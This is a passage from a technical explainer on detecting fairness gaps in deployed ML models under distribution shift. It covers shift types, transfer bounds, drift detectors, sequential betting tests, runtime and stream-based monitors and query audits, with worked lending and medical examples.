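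After such a shift, a model may still rank people in the right order while the number scoring above a fixed threshold changes greatly. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening system that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography scanner, although the AI model was unchanged. If clinics serving mainly one group had installed the update first, a gap in recall rates would have opened between that group and the rest.

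An input's distribution can also change within each group while its overall distribution stays the same. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 loan applications with two inputs, age and income. At first the two were unrelated, and the model approved loans almost entirely on income. They then kept the overall distribution of income but made older people poorer and younger people richer, and let age affect who deserved a loan. The approval rate fell from 58% to 36% for older applicants and rose from 52% to 72% for younger ones, so the ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's dropped from 1.11 to 0.50. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 91.5%. A test on overall income would have missed the change, but a test on income within each age group would have found it. Retraining the model for accuracy lowered the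 ratio further, to 0.32.

### The mix of groups changes

A change in the mix of groups can move the overall rates, but it does not by itself change the gaps between groups, because the rates within each group stay the same. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) considers a model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group's share of the population is π, the overall selection rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, and the size of the slope, 0.4, is the parity gap. An overall rate that moves with the mix when nothing else changes is therefore a sign that a gap already existed.

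The result applies only to the groups on the list. A change in who makes up a listed group can still move that group's rates. Suppose the farm workers had all been women and had made up a tenth of the women who repaid, and the model had wrongly flagged 80% of these workers. The women's false positive rate would have risen from 10% to 17%, and the lender's script would have printed a gap of seven points. The script's ability to detect the harm therefore depended on the sex ratio of the farm workers, a group its designer had never considered.

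### Real shifts combine

Schrouff and colleagues looked for these shifts in two medical applications. In the first, a model identified skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on about 12,000 American cases and then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on American test cases and by as much as 12.86 points on the Colombian cases. To find out why, they tested separately whether the two countries differed in patients' age and sex, in the skin conditions found among patients of the same age and sex, and in the photographs of patients with the same age, sex and condition. The countries differed in all three, so none of the requirements for a gap to stay fixed was met.

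The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on patients in a hospital's general units and tested it on patients in the cardiac units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. A monitor that reported only the size of the largest gap would have shown almost no change. When the researchers adjusted the model to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units, the equalised-odds gap practically vanished there but rose from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units.

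A designer can therefore predict the effect of each pure shift, but usually can't infer the cause from an alarm. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend checking performance first, then the population and the measuring equipment, and then the way people assign labels. They say that even when the causes are known, nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of the damage each one caused.

### How far a guarantee carries

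*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) bounds the parity gap across a range of possible shifts of two kinds. If base rates change, the new gap is at most the old gap plus, for each group, the largest expected change in its base rate times the difference between its TPR and FPR. In the recession example this gives 0 + 0.2 × 0.6, or the 12 points found above. But the bound ignores the direction of the changes, so if both groups' base rates rose by 20 points, it would allow a gap of 24 points although the true gap would be zero.

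For covariate shift, the addition for each group is √(s(1 − s)V), where s is the old selection rate and V is the variance of the ratio of each input's new frequency to its old one. In the example with two income bands, low incomes became 0.6 times as common and high incomes 1.4 times, so V is 0.16. The bound is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16), or 20 points, which is how far the women's selection rate fell. The quantity s(1 − s) is largest at a selection rate of 50%, so parity is most exposed there.

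Chen and colleagues checked the bounds on 1.6 million American census records, using models that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000. Changes between 2014 and 2018 mostly resembled label shift. The bound overestimated how much the gap between women and men changed, but it had the right order of magnitude. Differences between states were closer to covariate shift, and there the parity bound was useful only for some thresholds. When both kinds of shift occur together, the two bounds can't simply be added, which limits their use in cases like the Colombian one.

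Later work certifies a model against many distributions at once. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the worst gap over all data sets within a chosen distance of the observed one, where distance means how far people's inputs would have to move to turn one data set into the other. But their method treats the recorded groups and outcomes as exact, so the share of people with each combination of group and outcome stays fixed. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a rise in one group's base rate from 30% to 50%, however large a distance the auditor chooses. Taturyan and colleagues instead train models whose guarantee covers every mix of the listed groups, but they hold the distribution of inputs and outcomes within each group fixed. With either method, someone must decide beforehand which kind of change to guard against.

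### Detecting that the data have changed

Drift detectors don't need such a decision, and most don't need outcomes either. A typical one applies a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) compare three designs in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*. The first trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones, and reports a change if the classifier does better than chance on images it has not seen. The second measures how similar images are within each set and across the two sets, and reports a change if the similarity within sets is clearly higher. The third, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses only the monitored model's output scores. For each score, it compares the share of old cases at or below that score with the share of new cases, and takes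 the largest difference.

An out-of-distribution detector instead scores how familiar each input looks and raises an alarm if the score is too low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual scores measure something other than familiarity. Some use the model's uncertainty, but a model is also uncertain about familiar cases, such as an ordinary salaried applicant on the borderline. Others use the distance between an input's internal features and those of the training data, but that distance can also be large for a familiar kind of case. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, in a test of 40 methods on seven benchmarks, changing only the colour of a foreign mark in an image could make detection worse.

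Even a perfect familiarity score would not detect a change in the mix of familiar people. Koch and colleagues give the example of an eye-screening model that was validated on patients from many places but that hospitals use mostly in an area where one ethnic group predominates. Each image resembles some of the validation images, so none is out of distribution. A two-sample test can still detect the change because it compares whole sets of images.

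These methods can react to groups that nobody listed. If the lender had run a two-sample test on payment dates, it would probably have raised an alarm soon after the farm workers arrived. But the alarm would have shown only that payment patterns had changed. The test would have raised the same alarm if the model had judged the farm workers perfectly, so somebody would still have had to compare their flags with their repayments. A test on inputs would have found nothing in the recession that ruined women with sound applications, because the inputs had not changed.

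Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test directly for harm by checking whether any subgroup above a minimum size has lost more accuracy than a set tolerance. Their method attributes the loss either to changed inputs or to a changed relation between inputs and outcome, then looks for the variables responsible. To separate the two causes, it estimates the old error rate for people with each set of inputs and averages these rates over the new population. The difference between this average and the old overall error rate is attributed to the inputs, and the rest of the change to the relation. For the women with sound applications, the error rate rose from 20% to 32%, and the method would attribute the whole increase to the relation. The test requires outcomes from the new setting, and an expert has to choose the minimum size and the tolerance.

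### How an average hides a small group

Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. One subgroup could account for most of this small loss. Suppose a group makes up 5% of cases and its error rate rises from 10% to 30%, while everyone else's stays at 10%. The overall error rate rises by only one point, to 11% (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30%). If everyone else's error rate fell by just over one point at the same time, the overall rate would not change.

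With 1,000 cases a month, the change raises the number of errors from 100 to 110. Chance alone typically moves that total by nine or ten, so the increase wouldn't give anyone much reason to investigate. Within the group, errors would rise from 5 to 15 in 50 cases, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 months if the error rate hadn't changed. Counting errors separately by group therefore makes the harm obvious, provided that somebody has defined the group and that it has enough cases. With only 100 cases a month, the group would have five, and its expected number of errors would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. Ferrara calculates the smallest disparity that a test can detect for a given group size, and in a small enough group even a large disparity is indistinguishable from noise.

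The table gives the effect of each shift when it occurs alone. When shifts combine, any of the measures may move.

| Shift | Measures that can move | Measures that stay fixed | Signal to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome more common in one group, with people of the same group and outcome looking as before | Selection rates, statistical parity, false discovery rates | True and false positive rates, equalised odds | Base rate in each group |
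| Different outcomes for the same inputs | True and false positive rates, equalised odds, false discovery rates | Selection rates, statistical parity | Recent outcomes against predictions, by group; changes in definitions |
| Different inputs within a group | Selection rates, true and false positive rates, false discovery rates | Error rate among people with identical inputs | Two-sample tests on inputs and scores within each group; equipment changes |
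| Different mix of listed groups | Overall selection and error rates | All gaps between listed groups | Each group's share of cases |
| Growth of an unlisted group inside listed ones | Every rate of the listed groups; gaps too, unless the rates move equally | None for certain | Two-sample tests on all inputs together, then outcomes for the people who differ |

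## Testing a known gap as decisions arrive

A monitor's outcome counts for each group vary by chance, so the lender's manager needs a way to tell a real gap from an unusual month. The usual tool is a significance test, which gives the probability that a fair model would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. A common rule is to raise an alarm when this probability is below 5%.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

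The rule works for a single test on a fixed set of records, and statisticians are still improving such tests. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) derived one that takes little computation and gives confidence intervals for the disparities of several groups. But its guarantee covers one analysis of one set of independent records, while a monitor analyses new records every week.

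Suppose the model is perfectly fair and the lender tests each week's new cases separately. The chance of no false alarms in a year is 0.95⁵², or 7%, so the chance of at least one is 93%. If the lender instead reruns the test each week on all the data so far, the tests share data and the chance of at least one false alarm is lower, about a third in the first year, but it keeps rising towards certainty as long as the lender keeps testing.

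The lender could make later tests stricter. If it tests the first batch at a level of 2.5%, the second at 1.25%, and keeps halving the level, the total chance of a false alarm stays below 5%. By the tenth batch, however, it would need a result that a fair model produces only about once in 20,000 batches, so it would miss many real gaps.

### A bet against the model

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) gives a sequential test, which the lender can check after every decision without raising the false alarm rate. The null hypothesis, the claim the test tries to reject, is that the model's average output is the same in both groups (μ₀ = μ₁). This is statistical parity if the auditor includes everyone. If the auditor includes only people who repaid, it is equal false positive rates, which the lender's script checks.

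The method works like a gambling game. A gambler who suspects the model of unfairness starts with a wealth of K₀ = 1 and bets on pairs of decisions, one from each group. Let Y0ₜ and Y1ₜ be the two outputs in pair t, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. After each pair, the gambler's wealth becomes

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Y0ₜ − Y1ₜ)).

The bet λₜ lies between −1 and 1, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the pair. A positive λₜ is a bet that the model favours group 0. With λₜ = 0.4, wealth grows by 40% if the model approves only the applicant from group 0, and shrinks by 40% if it approves only the applicant from group 1. Wealth doesn't change if both applicants get the same decision.

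If the model is fair, the difference Y0ₜ − Y1ₜ averages zero. The gambler chose λₜ beforehand, so the expected value of the multiplier is 1, whatever the earlier results were. No betting strategy can therefore make wealth grow on average. Wealth is then a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value.

The gambler may still get lucky, but by Ville's inequality, if the model is fair, the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. To see why the bound holds, suppose the model is fair and the gambler stops on reaching 20. Expected wealth is still at most 1. If the gambler had a probability p of reaching 20, expected wealth would be at least 20p, so p can't exceed 1/20. The test can therefore reject fairness as soon as wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, even if it runs forever.

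Low wealth doesn't show that the model is fair, because the test has no rule for accepting the null hypothesis. If the audit's funding runs out before the test rejects, the auditor can take an optional last step. The auditor draws a number U uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and rejects if wealth is at least U/α. At α = 0.05, an audit that ended with a wealth of 8 would have a 40% chance of rejecting. The auditor may take this step only once, and Chugg and colleagues advise waiting if more data might arrive.

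### How long detection takes

Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from the other. In 36% of pairs it approves only the first applicant, in 16% only the second, and in the remaining 48% it treats both alike. The best fixed bet is λ = (0.36 − 0.16)/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.385. The logarithm of wealth then grows on average by

0.36 × ln(1.385) + 0.16 × ln(0.615) = 0.0395

per pair. Wealth has to grow twentyfold, and ln(20) is 3.00, so rejection takes about 3.00/0.0395, or 76 pairs. With approval rates of 52% and 48%, the growth is only 0.0016 per pair and rejection takes about 1,870 pairs. The gap is a fifth as large and takes about 25 times as long to detect.

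A gambler who knew the best bet would already know the approval rates, so a real test takes longer. Chugg and colleagues set λ with an algorithm called the online Newton step. It starts with no bet, adjusts λ after each pair according to the results so far, and never goes beyond ½ in either direction. They prove that if the gap is Δ, the expected number of pairs is at most of the order of

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)),

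and that no test can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The formula is useful for comparing gaps, but less so for planning an audit. With the constants from the proof, it allows about 23,000 pairs for the bank with rates of 60% and 40%.

The test needs new cases from both groups before it can bet, so the smaller group sets the pace. With the best fixed bets, the delays are roughly as follows:

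| New cases a month from the smaller group | Rates of 60% and 40% | Rates of 52% and 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 months | 31 years |
| 50 | 7 weeks | 3 years |
| 500 | 5 days | 4 months |

When several cases from the larger group arrive in the meantime, Chugg and colleagues bet using their average. This removes most of the chance variation in the larger group but not in the smaller one, so it can cut the delays by only about half. Fifteen years is still too long to be useful. A monitor can therefore list a small group, follow a valid procedure and still be practically unable to detect a moderate harm to that group.

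Measures that depend on outcomes take even longer, because the lender learns who repaid only when the loans end. Some monitors avoid this wait by not using outcomes, but they require further assumptions.

Given enough data, the test also detects gaps too small to matter. If the lender wrongly flags 10.5% of one group and 9.5% of the other, the test needs about 10,800 pairs to detect the difference. Chugg and colleagues therefore offer a version that tolerates gaps up to a chosen ε. The gambler splits the starting wealth between two games, one for each direction of bias, and subtracts ε from the difference in each. The test rejects if either game multiplies its stake by 2/α, which is 40 when α is 0.05. Detection time now depends on 1/(Δ − ε)². With a tolerance of five points, a six-point gap takes somewhat more than 36 times as long to detect as it would with no tolerance, because the logarithm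 also grows.

The paper's description of this version lets λ be negative, which would break the guarantee. With a gap of zero, the difference minus ε is negative on average, so a gambler using a negative λ would grow rich and the test would eventually reject a perfectly fair model. Keeping λ at zero or above in both games prevents this.

### Tests on credit and census data

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one. They ran the permutation test on successive batches of data, first at the same significance level each time, as an incautious analyst might, and then with the level halved for each new batch.

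The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each of two data sets. The credit model predicted default, and its true positive rates for people with and without a university education differed by 3.4 percentage points. The census model predicted who had public health insurance, and its true positive rates for people with and without eyesight problems differed by 9 percentage points. To measure false alarms, they also made a fair version of each model by adding the gap to every output for the group with the lower average. They repeated each test 300 times, with target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

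The uncorrected permutation test raised far more false alarms than its target allowed. It sometimes detected the real gap sooner than betting did, but only in settings where it also raised a false alarm on the fair model more than half the time. The corrected version was too conservative and slower than betting. Betting kept false alarms within its target and was nearly always the fastest method at a given false alarm rate. In these experiments, the researchers fed old data to the tests one case at a time. The results support the claims about speed and error rates, but they don't show how an organisation would respond to the alarms.

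### Changing models and uneven samples

An organisation may retrain its model during the audit, or the population may change. The betting test can stay the same, but its hypotheses must change. The null hypothesis becomes that the two groups have equal averages at every step, even if those averages change over time. The alternative is that there is always a gap from some step onwards. A gap that opens for two months and then closes fits neither hypothesis, and the test may or may not detect it.

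In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. All the tests took longer to reject the hypothesis of fairness, but the betting test kept its false alarm rate within the target. Even the corrected permutation test now had a false alarm rate above 10% in quite a few cases, because it assumes that observations are interchangeable over time.

The auditor may also have data collected for another purpose, in which some kinds of people are rare. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each output by how common that kind of person is in the population, divided by how often the sampling policy selects them. The policy may differ between groups and change over time, as long as the auditor knows it. If the auditor has only an estimate of the population, the test needs limits on the estimate's error.

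Large weights make the bets riskier, so the method has to bet less. If a policy picks some people at a fifth of their share of the population, their weight is 5, the bets shrink to a tenth, and the bound on detection time grows about a hundredfold. Chugg and colleagues tried three uneven policies on synthetic health insurance data, where a model predicted an average risk of 23.5% for men and 17.4% for women. One policy drew 70% of its cases from a single region. The test became slower but still outperformed permutation tests run on representative samples.

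### Noticing a change that comes late

A test designed to stop once can be slow to catch a change in the third year of monitoring, because the gambler's wealth reflects every past bet, including those made while the model was fair. Suppose the gambler kept betting 0.385 while the bank approved 50% of each group. The logarithm of wealth would fall by about 0.04 per pair, as fast as it rises when the rates are 60% and 40%. After 1,000 fair pairs, the gambler would need about 1,090 unfair pairs, instead of 76, to reach a wealth of 20.

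The online Newton step loses less because it bets little while the model looks fair. But once the model becomes unfair, it has to learn from data in which the fair pairs outnumber the unfair ones. Chugg and colleagues' main bound on when the monitor detects a change is the change's starting time plus the usual detection time, up to a constant factor. The factor matters because their proof allows the delay after a change at step n to be as long as n itself. A monitor that has run for two years before a change might therefore need another two years to detect it.

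One remedy is a window, which keeps only recent decisions. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring tool that lets a user request a probability over the whole history or over a window such as the last 60 seconds. The length of the window is hard to choose. If a fair model approves both groups at a rate of 50% and the window holds 100 decisions from each, the measured gap exceeds ten points by chance in about 16% of windows. With 1,000 decisions from each group this almost never happens, but a small group may take years to accumulate that many.

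Another remedy is to restart the test, for example by giving the gambler a fresh stake of 1 every month. But each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm. If each month's test allows 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 46% over a year. The lender can avoid this by dividing one stake in advance among 24 gamblers who start in successive months. Their combined wealth is still a martingale, so a threshold of 20 still limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole period. A gambler with 1/24 of the stake has to multiply it by at most 480 instead of 20. At rates of 60% and 40%, that takes about 156 pairs, only twice as many as before.

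Change detectors give up the lifetime guarantee and instead limit how often false alarms occur. In the classic design, called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), the gambler's wealth returns to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so losses during a long fair period don't delay later detection. Because of the resets, wealth will eventually reach any threshold by luck, but with a threshold of 10,000, a fair model produces a false alarm on average no more than once in 10,000 pairs. With the bet from the example, the detector would detect the change to 60% and 40% after about 233 pairs, however late the change came. A lender that expects to investigate an occasional false alarm is probably better served by this design than by a test that can reject only once.

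### Estimating the gap after every event

When the test rejects its null hypothesis, the lender learns that a gap exists, but not how large it is. The runtime monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) give an interval for the gap after each event, such as "between 3 and 9 points", and a probability that the interval contains the true gap. In the paper's experiments, each update took less than a millisecond.

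These monitors treat the system as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a lending example, an applicant from group A or B arrives and the bank says yes or no. The monitor counts how often "yes" follows an applicant from each group and calculates how far the observed difference between the groups could be from the true one. It doesn't need to know the probabilities beforehand, but they must stay the same. Retraining the model would change them, which the betting test allows but these monitors don't.

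The guarantee can be pointwise or uniform. A *pointwise* guarantee of 95% means that at any one moment the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value. A *uniform* guarantee means that, with 95% probability, every interval the monitor ever produces contains the true value. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a pointwise monitor run forever will almost surely be wrong at least once. A lender that raised an alarm whenever a pointwise interval excluded zero would have the same problem as one that repeated an ordinary test every week. The group's earlier monitors had only pointwise guarantees, and the 2025 paper added uniform ones.

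The stronger guarantee makes the intervals wider. For a single approval rate that never changes, Cano and colleagues give the margins of error after t decisions as

pointwise: √(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

uniform: √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln(t)/√6) + ln(2/δ)) / t)

where δ is the allowed probability of error. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 decisions, the margins are 4.3 and 9.4 points. For the difference between two groups they double. By the second formula, the interval for rates of 52% and 48% would exclude zero only after about 24,000 pairs. The betting test's 1,870 assumes the best bet, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but an interval that must always be right does need far more data than a test that only has to reject zero.

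When the monitor can't observe everything that matters, such as an applicant's credit score, Henzinger and colleagues must also assume that the process has settled into its long-run pattern and that someone knows an upper limit on its mixing time. The mixing time is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the process. Cano and colleagues explain why this matters with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. If someone tosses the same coin for a long while before switching, heads and tails balance in the long run, but a monitor that assumed a single coin would confidently report a bias. The margin of error therefore grows with the square root of the mixing time, and if the limit is 10 steps, the monitor needs about 90 times as many observations for the same precision.

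Lending can also change the applicants. In an example from *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), an applicant's credit score rises by a point if they repay a loan, falls by a point if they default, and stays the same if the bank refuses them. A bank that refuses one group more often could widen the difference in scores over time. Cano and colleagues describe a monitor for this type of change, but it must be given the rule for how each outcome changes the quantity of interest, and only the starting value can be unknown.

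Estimating a long-run average requires some assumption of this sort. Cano and colleagues imagine a coin that lands tails until some step k and heads ever after. Before step k, nobody can tell it from a coin that always lands tails, so no monitor can estimate the long-run average for every possible process. The lender's script correctly computes the average of past decisions without any assumptions, but using that average to judge the model's underlying tendency requires them.

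### Events that arrive on different dates

In many systems, the prediction and the outcome arrive years apart, and the monitor has to match them. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) does this with RTLola, a language for writing calculations over streams of dated events. Engineers had previously used it to monitor systems such as unmanned aircraft. For COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, a short program opens a record when a court screens a defendant and checks for a new offence for 730 days. It then adds the case to the counts for the defendant's group and closes the record.

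Early estimates from a handful of cases jump around, so the monitor mixes in a prior belief. If S people meet a condition, such as being a woman who applied for a job, and s of them got the good result, the estimate is

(s + γκ) / (S + κ).

This is the rate one would get after adding κ imaginary cases with a success rate of γ. In a simulated company that hired 50% of men and 20% of women, the researchers set γ to 0.5 and κ to 24. If the company has hired two of ten women and five of ten men, the estimates are 41% and 50%. The raw gap of 30 points shrinks to 9, just below their alarm threshold of 10. As real cases accumulated, they outweighed the imaginary ones, and the monitor raised alarms steadily from about time point 85. A simulated company that hired men and women at the same rate never triggered an alarm.

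The researchers also replayed COMPAS screenings from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The test could not give a result for the first two years because no defendant could yet be counted as not having reoffended. Within another month, the gap in false positive rates between African-American and European-American defendants passed ten percentage points, and it stayed well above that. Journalists had found the same disparity only in a retrospective investigation. The researchers consider two years a short wait for a tool that courts use for a long time, but courts would have kept using the scores during those two years.

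Baumeister and colleagues chose the threshold and the prior by simulating fair and unfair systems and comparing the number of alarms, rather than deriving them from a proof. In a simulation of students applying for seminars, one algorithm picked students at random and another tried to equalise acceptance rates between men and women. With a threshold of ten points and κ = 80, the random algorithm raised 187 times as many alarms as the equalising one, but with κ = 30 it raised only about six times as many. How well the settings work therefore depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real stream of decisions, including the number of applicants.

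FairMon, the 2026 tool with the windows, is the successor to these monitors. It shortens the programs and plots the results live. Its developers tried it on the Google Play Store's December 2025 decisions in the European Union's database of content-moderation decisions. For each language, they plotted the daily share of automated decisions. The share was always above 90% for Italian and English, but it often fell below 80% for German. On weekends, moderation in German came close to full automation. The program compared languages and contained no rule about weekdays, so the developers must have noticed this pattern on the plot. A fixed monitor can therefore help people discover something new, even though its alarms cover only what the program specifies.

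### Audits by outsiders

An outside auditor often can't watch the stream and has to send test cases to the model, perhaps at a cost for each. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a sequential test for this situation that, unlike the basic betting test, can declare a model compliant. After each query, the test finds the pair of group rates that makes the results most likely, once among pairs with a gap above the tolerance and once among pairs with a gap within it. The test statistic is the logarithm of the first likelihood divided by the second. The auditor declares a violation if the statistic reaches 2.77 or higher, and compliance if it falls to −1.56 or lower. If neither happens within 4,000 queries or before the test cases run out, the audit is inconclusive.

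The researchers audited models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, with a tolerance of five points between men and women. They compared three levels of access: the decision alone, the score between 0 and 1, and the logit, which is the unbounded number that the model converts into the score. These are the average numbers of queries for statistical parity:

| Data and true gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
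|---|---|---|---|
| Californian census data, 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, an older income data set, 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

More access made these audits faster, but a test on scores or logits measures a different gap, the one between the groups' average scores or logits. Those averages can differ even if the decisions don't, and the test needs its own tolerance. When the researchers tested for equal true positive rates on the Californian data, the audit of decisions usually cleared the model, but the audit of logits was often inconclusive.

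Gaps near the tolerance were the hardest to judge. On the Adult data, the true positive rates differed by 7.5 points, and the audit of decisions detected the violation in only 20% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest. A conventional test that used all 3,362 available cases was right every time. The sequential test's limits of 2.77 and −1.56 come from a simpler classical problem, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues say these limits don't guarantee exact error rates here. The audit also assumes that the model stays fixed while the auditor queries it.

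### Requirements and guarantees

| Method | Requires | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Betting test (Chugg and colleagues) | New outputs from both groups; known sampling weights if the sample is uneven | A chosen limit on the chance of ever rejecting a fair model; eventual rejection if a gap opens and lasts |
| Runtime monitor, all states visible (Henzinger and colleagues) | Fixed probabilities of moving between states | An interval that contains the true gap with a chosen probability, at each moment or at all moments |
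| Runtime monitor, some states hidden (Henzinger and colleagues) | Also a settled process and a limit on its mixing time | The same for the long-run gap, with wider intervals |
| Stream-based monitor (Baumeister and colleagues) | Dated events, a prior and a threshold, tuned by simulation | No proven limit on false alarms |
| Audit by queries (Pitsiorlas and colleagues) | A fixed model, a pool of test cases and a tolerance | A verdict of violation, compliance or neither, without exact error rates |

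Somebody must name the groups and the measure before any method in the table can start, and the method can then detect only a change in the size of a listed gap. With equal numbers of men and women among the seasonal farm workers, the expected multiplier of a betting test on sex would have stayed at 1, so the chance of an alarm would have been at most 5% however many of the workers the model harmed. If somebody had listed farm workers as a group, and the model wrongly flagged 80% of them and 10% of everyone else, a bet of ½ would have reached the threshold after about 11 pairs.

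## Monitoring without outcomes or group membership

To calculate a gap in false positive rates, a monitor needs each person's prediction, outcome and group. An organisation always has its own model's predictions, but it often doesn't know people's outcomes or groups.

### Comparing predictions before outcomes arrive

A monitor that knows only predictions and groups can still compare selection rates, and so test statistical parity. It can also compare the scores behind the decisions. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, describe a monitoring system that does this with a measure called Quantile Demographic Drift (QDD). The developer first lists the groups, names the field that records membership and sets an alert level. The system collects the scores for a period, such as a day, and sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest. It then cuts each sorted list into the same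 number of equal bins. With ten bins, the first holds the lowest-scoring tenth of each group. For each bin b,

QDD_b = average score of group 1 in bin b − average score of group 2 in bin b.

With a single bin, this is the difference between the two groups' averages. If each group has as many people as there are bins, it compares each person with the person of the same rank in the other group. More bins can reveal changes that cancel out in an average. If a model started scoring the lower-scoring half of women 10 points too low and the upper half 10 points too high, one bin would show no change, but two bins would show −10 and +10.

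Ghosh and colleagues tested the system on an invented model that predicts starting salaries, using 20,000 synthetic job seekers a day for three days, half of them women. On the second day they introduced a bug that erased women's postgraduate degrees, each of which added $20,000 to predicted salary. With one bin, QDD went from $156 to −$8,677, then returned to its normal range when they removed the bug. The published settings imply a smaller fall, of about $4,000, because only a fifth of the job seekers had such degrees, but either fall would stand out. The system also splits the gap by input, averaging each input's contribution to the predictions within each group and subtracting one group's average from the other's. Education accounted for most of the second day's gap, which would have led an engineer to the bug.

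The researchers argue that conventional measures would mostly have missed it. When they counted a predicted salary above $100,000 as the favourable result, the parity gap grew from 0.9 to 8.3 points, well below their alert level of 20. But the alert level caused that miss. A betting test with the best bet would have rejected the hypothesis of equal rates after about 440 of that day's 10,000 pairs.

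Ghosh and colleagues knew that the second day's gap was an error because they had caused it. If fewer women with postgraduate degrees had happened to apply that day, QDD would have fallen in the same way, even though the predictions were as good as before. Errors can also increase without a change in QDD. In the recession that ruined women with sound applications, the true positive rate for women fell by 24 points while the lender's scores stayed the same. Ghosh and colleagues call disparities measured without outcomes "best-case approximations" of actual discrimination and recommend using QDD alongside measures that need outcomes. QDD alone can show that predictions for women fell relative to those for men, by how much, and which input accounts for the change, but not whether the model now makes more mistakes about women.

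### Why more predictions do not reveal the errors

The model in the earlier example flags every borrower with a low income. Last year, 500 of 1,000 female borrowers had low incomes. This year 400 do, and nobody knows yet who will repay. The lender could assume that women in each income band default as often as before (covariate shift), or that defaulters and repayers each have the same mix of incomes as before (label shift).

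| | Low income, default | Low income, repay | High income, default | High income, repay | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 300 | 200 | 50 | 450 | 31% |
| This year, under covariate shift | 240 | 160 | 60 | 540 | 23% |
| This year, under label shift | 144 | 256 | 24 | 576 | 31% |

If the men's rate is still 31%, the gap is 8 points under the first assumption and zero under the second. The model's overall error rate for women has either fallen from 25% to 22% or risen to 28%. The lender can observe only that 400 women have low incomes and 600 have high ones, which is consistent with both rows. Even with a million more applications in the same proportions, the lender could not tell which row is correct.

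Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. Doing so also requires assumptions strong enough to leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their outcomes. Any method that estimates accuracy without outcomes therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, stated or not, and gives wrong answers when a different kind of shift occurs. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which no amount of old data with outcomes and new data without them could determine which of two inputs a model should rely on. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that output a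 set of possible answers, and lists assumptions that would help.

Covariate shift is one of them, provided that every kind of person in the new data also occurred in the old. The farm workers fail this condition. Label shift is another, and Asiaee and Aryan apply it separately within each group. The old true and false positive rates then still hold, so the lender needs only the new base rate. It can get this by rearranging the formula for the selection rate:

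p = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the recession that raised women's selection rate to 50%, the formula gives (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6, or 50%, which is correct. In the recession that ruined women with sound applications, the selection rate didn't change, so the formula still gives 30% instead of 50%, and the lender would keep reporting the old true positive rate. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows for the frequency of the outcome and a few of the inputs to shift together.

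Data without outcomes can sometimes refute an assumption. Last year, 86% of the women who defaulted and 31% of those who repaid had low incomes. Under label shift, the share of all women who have low incomes must lie between 31% and 86%, so a share of 25% in a large sample would rule out label shift. A share of 40% is compatible with label shift but doesn't confirm it.

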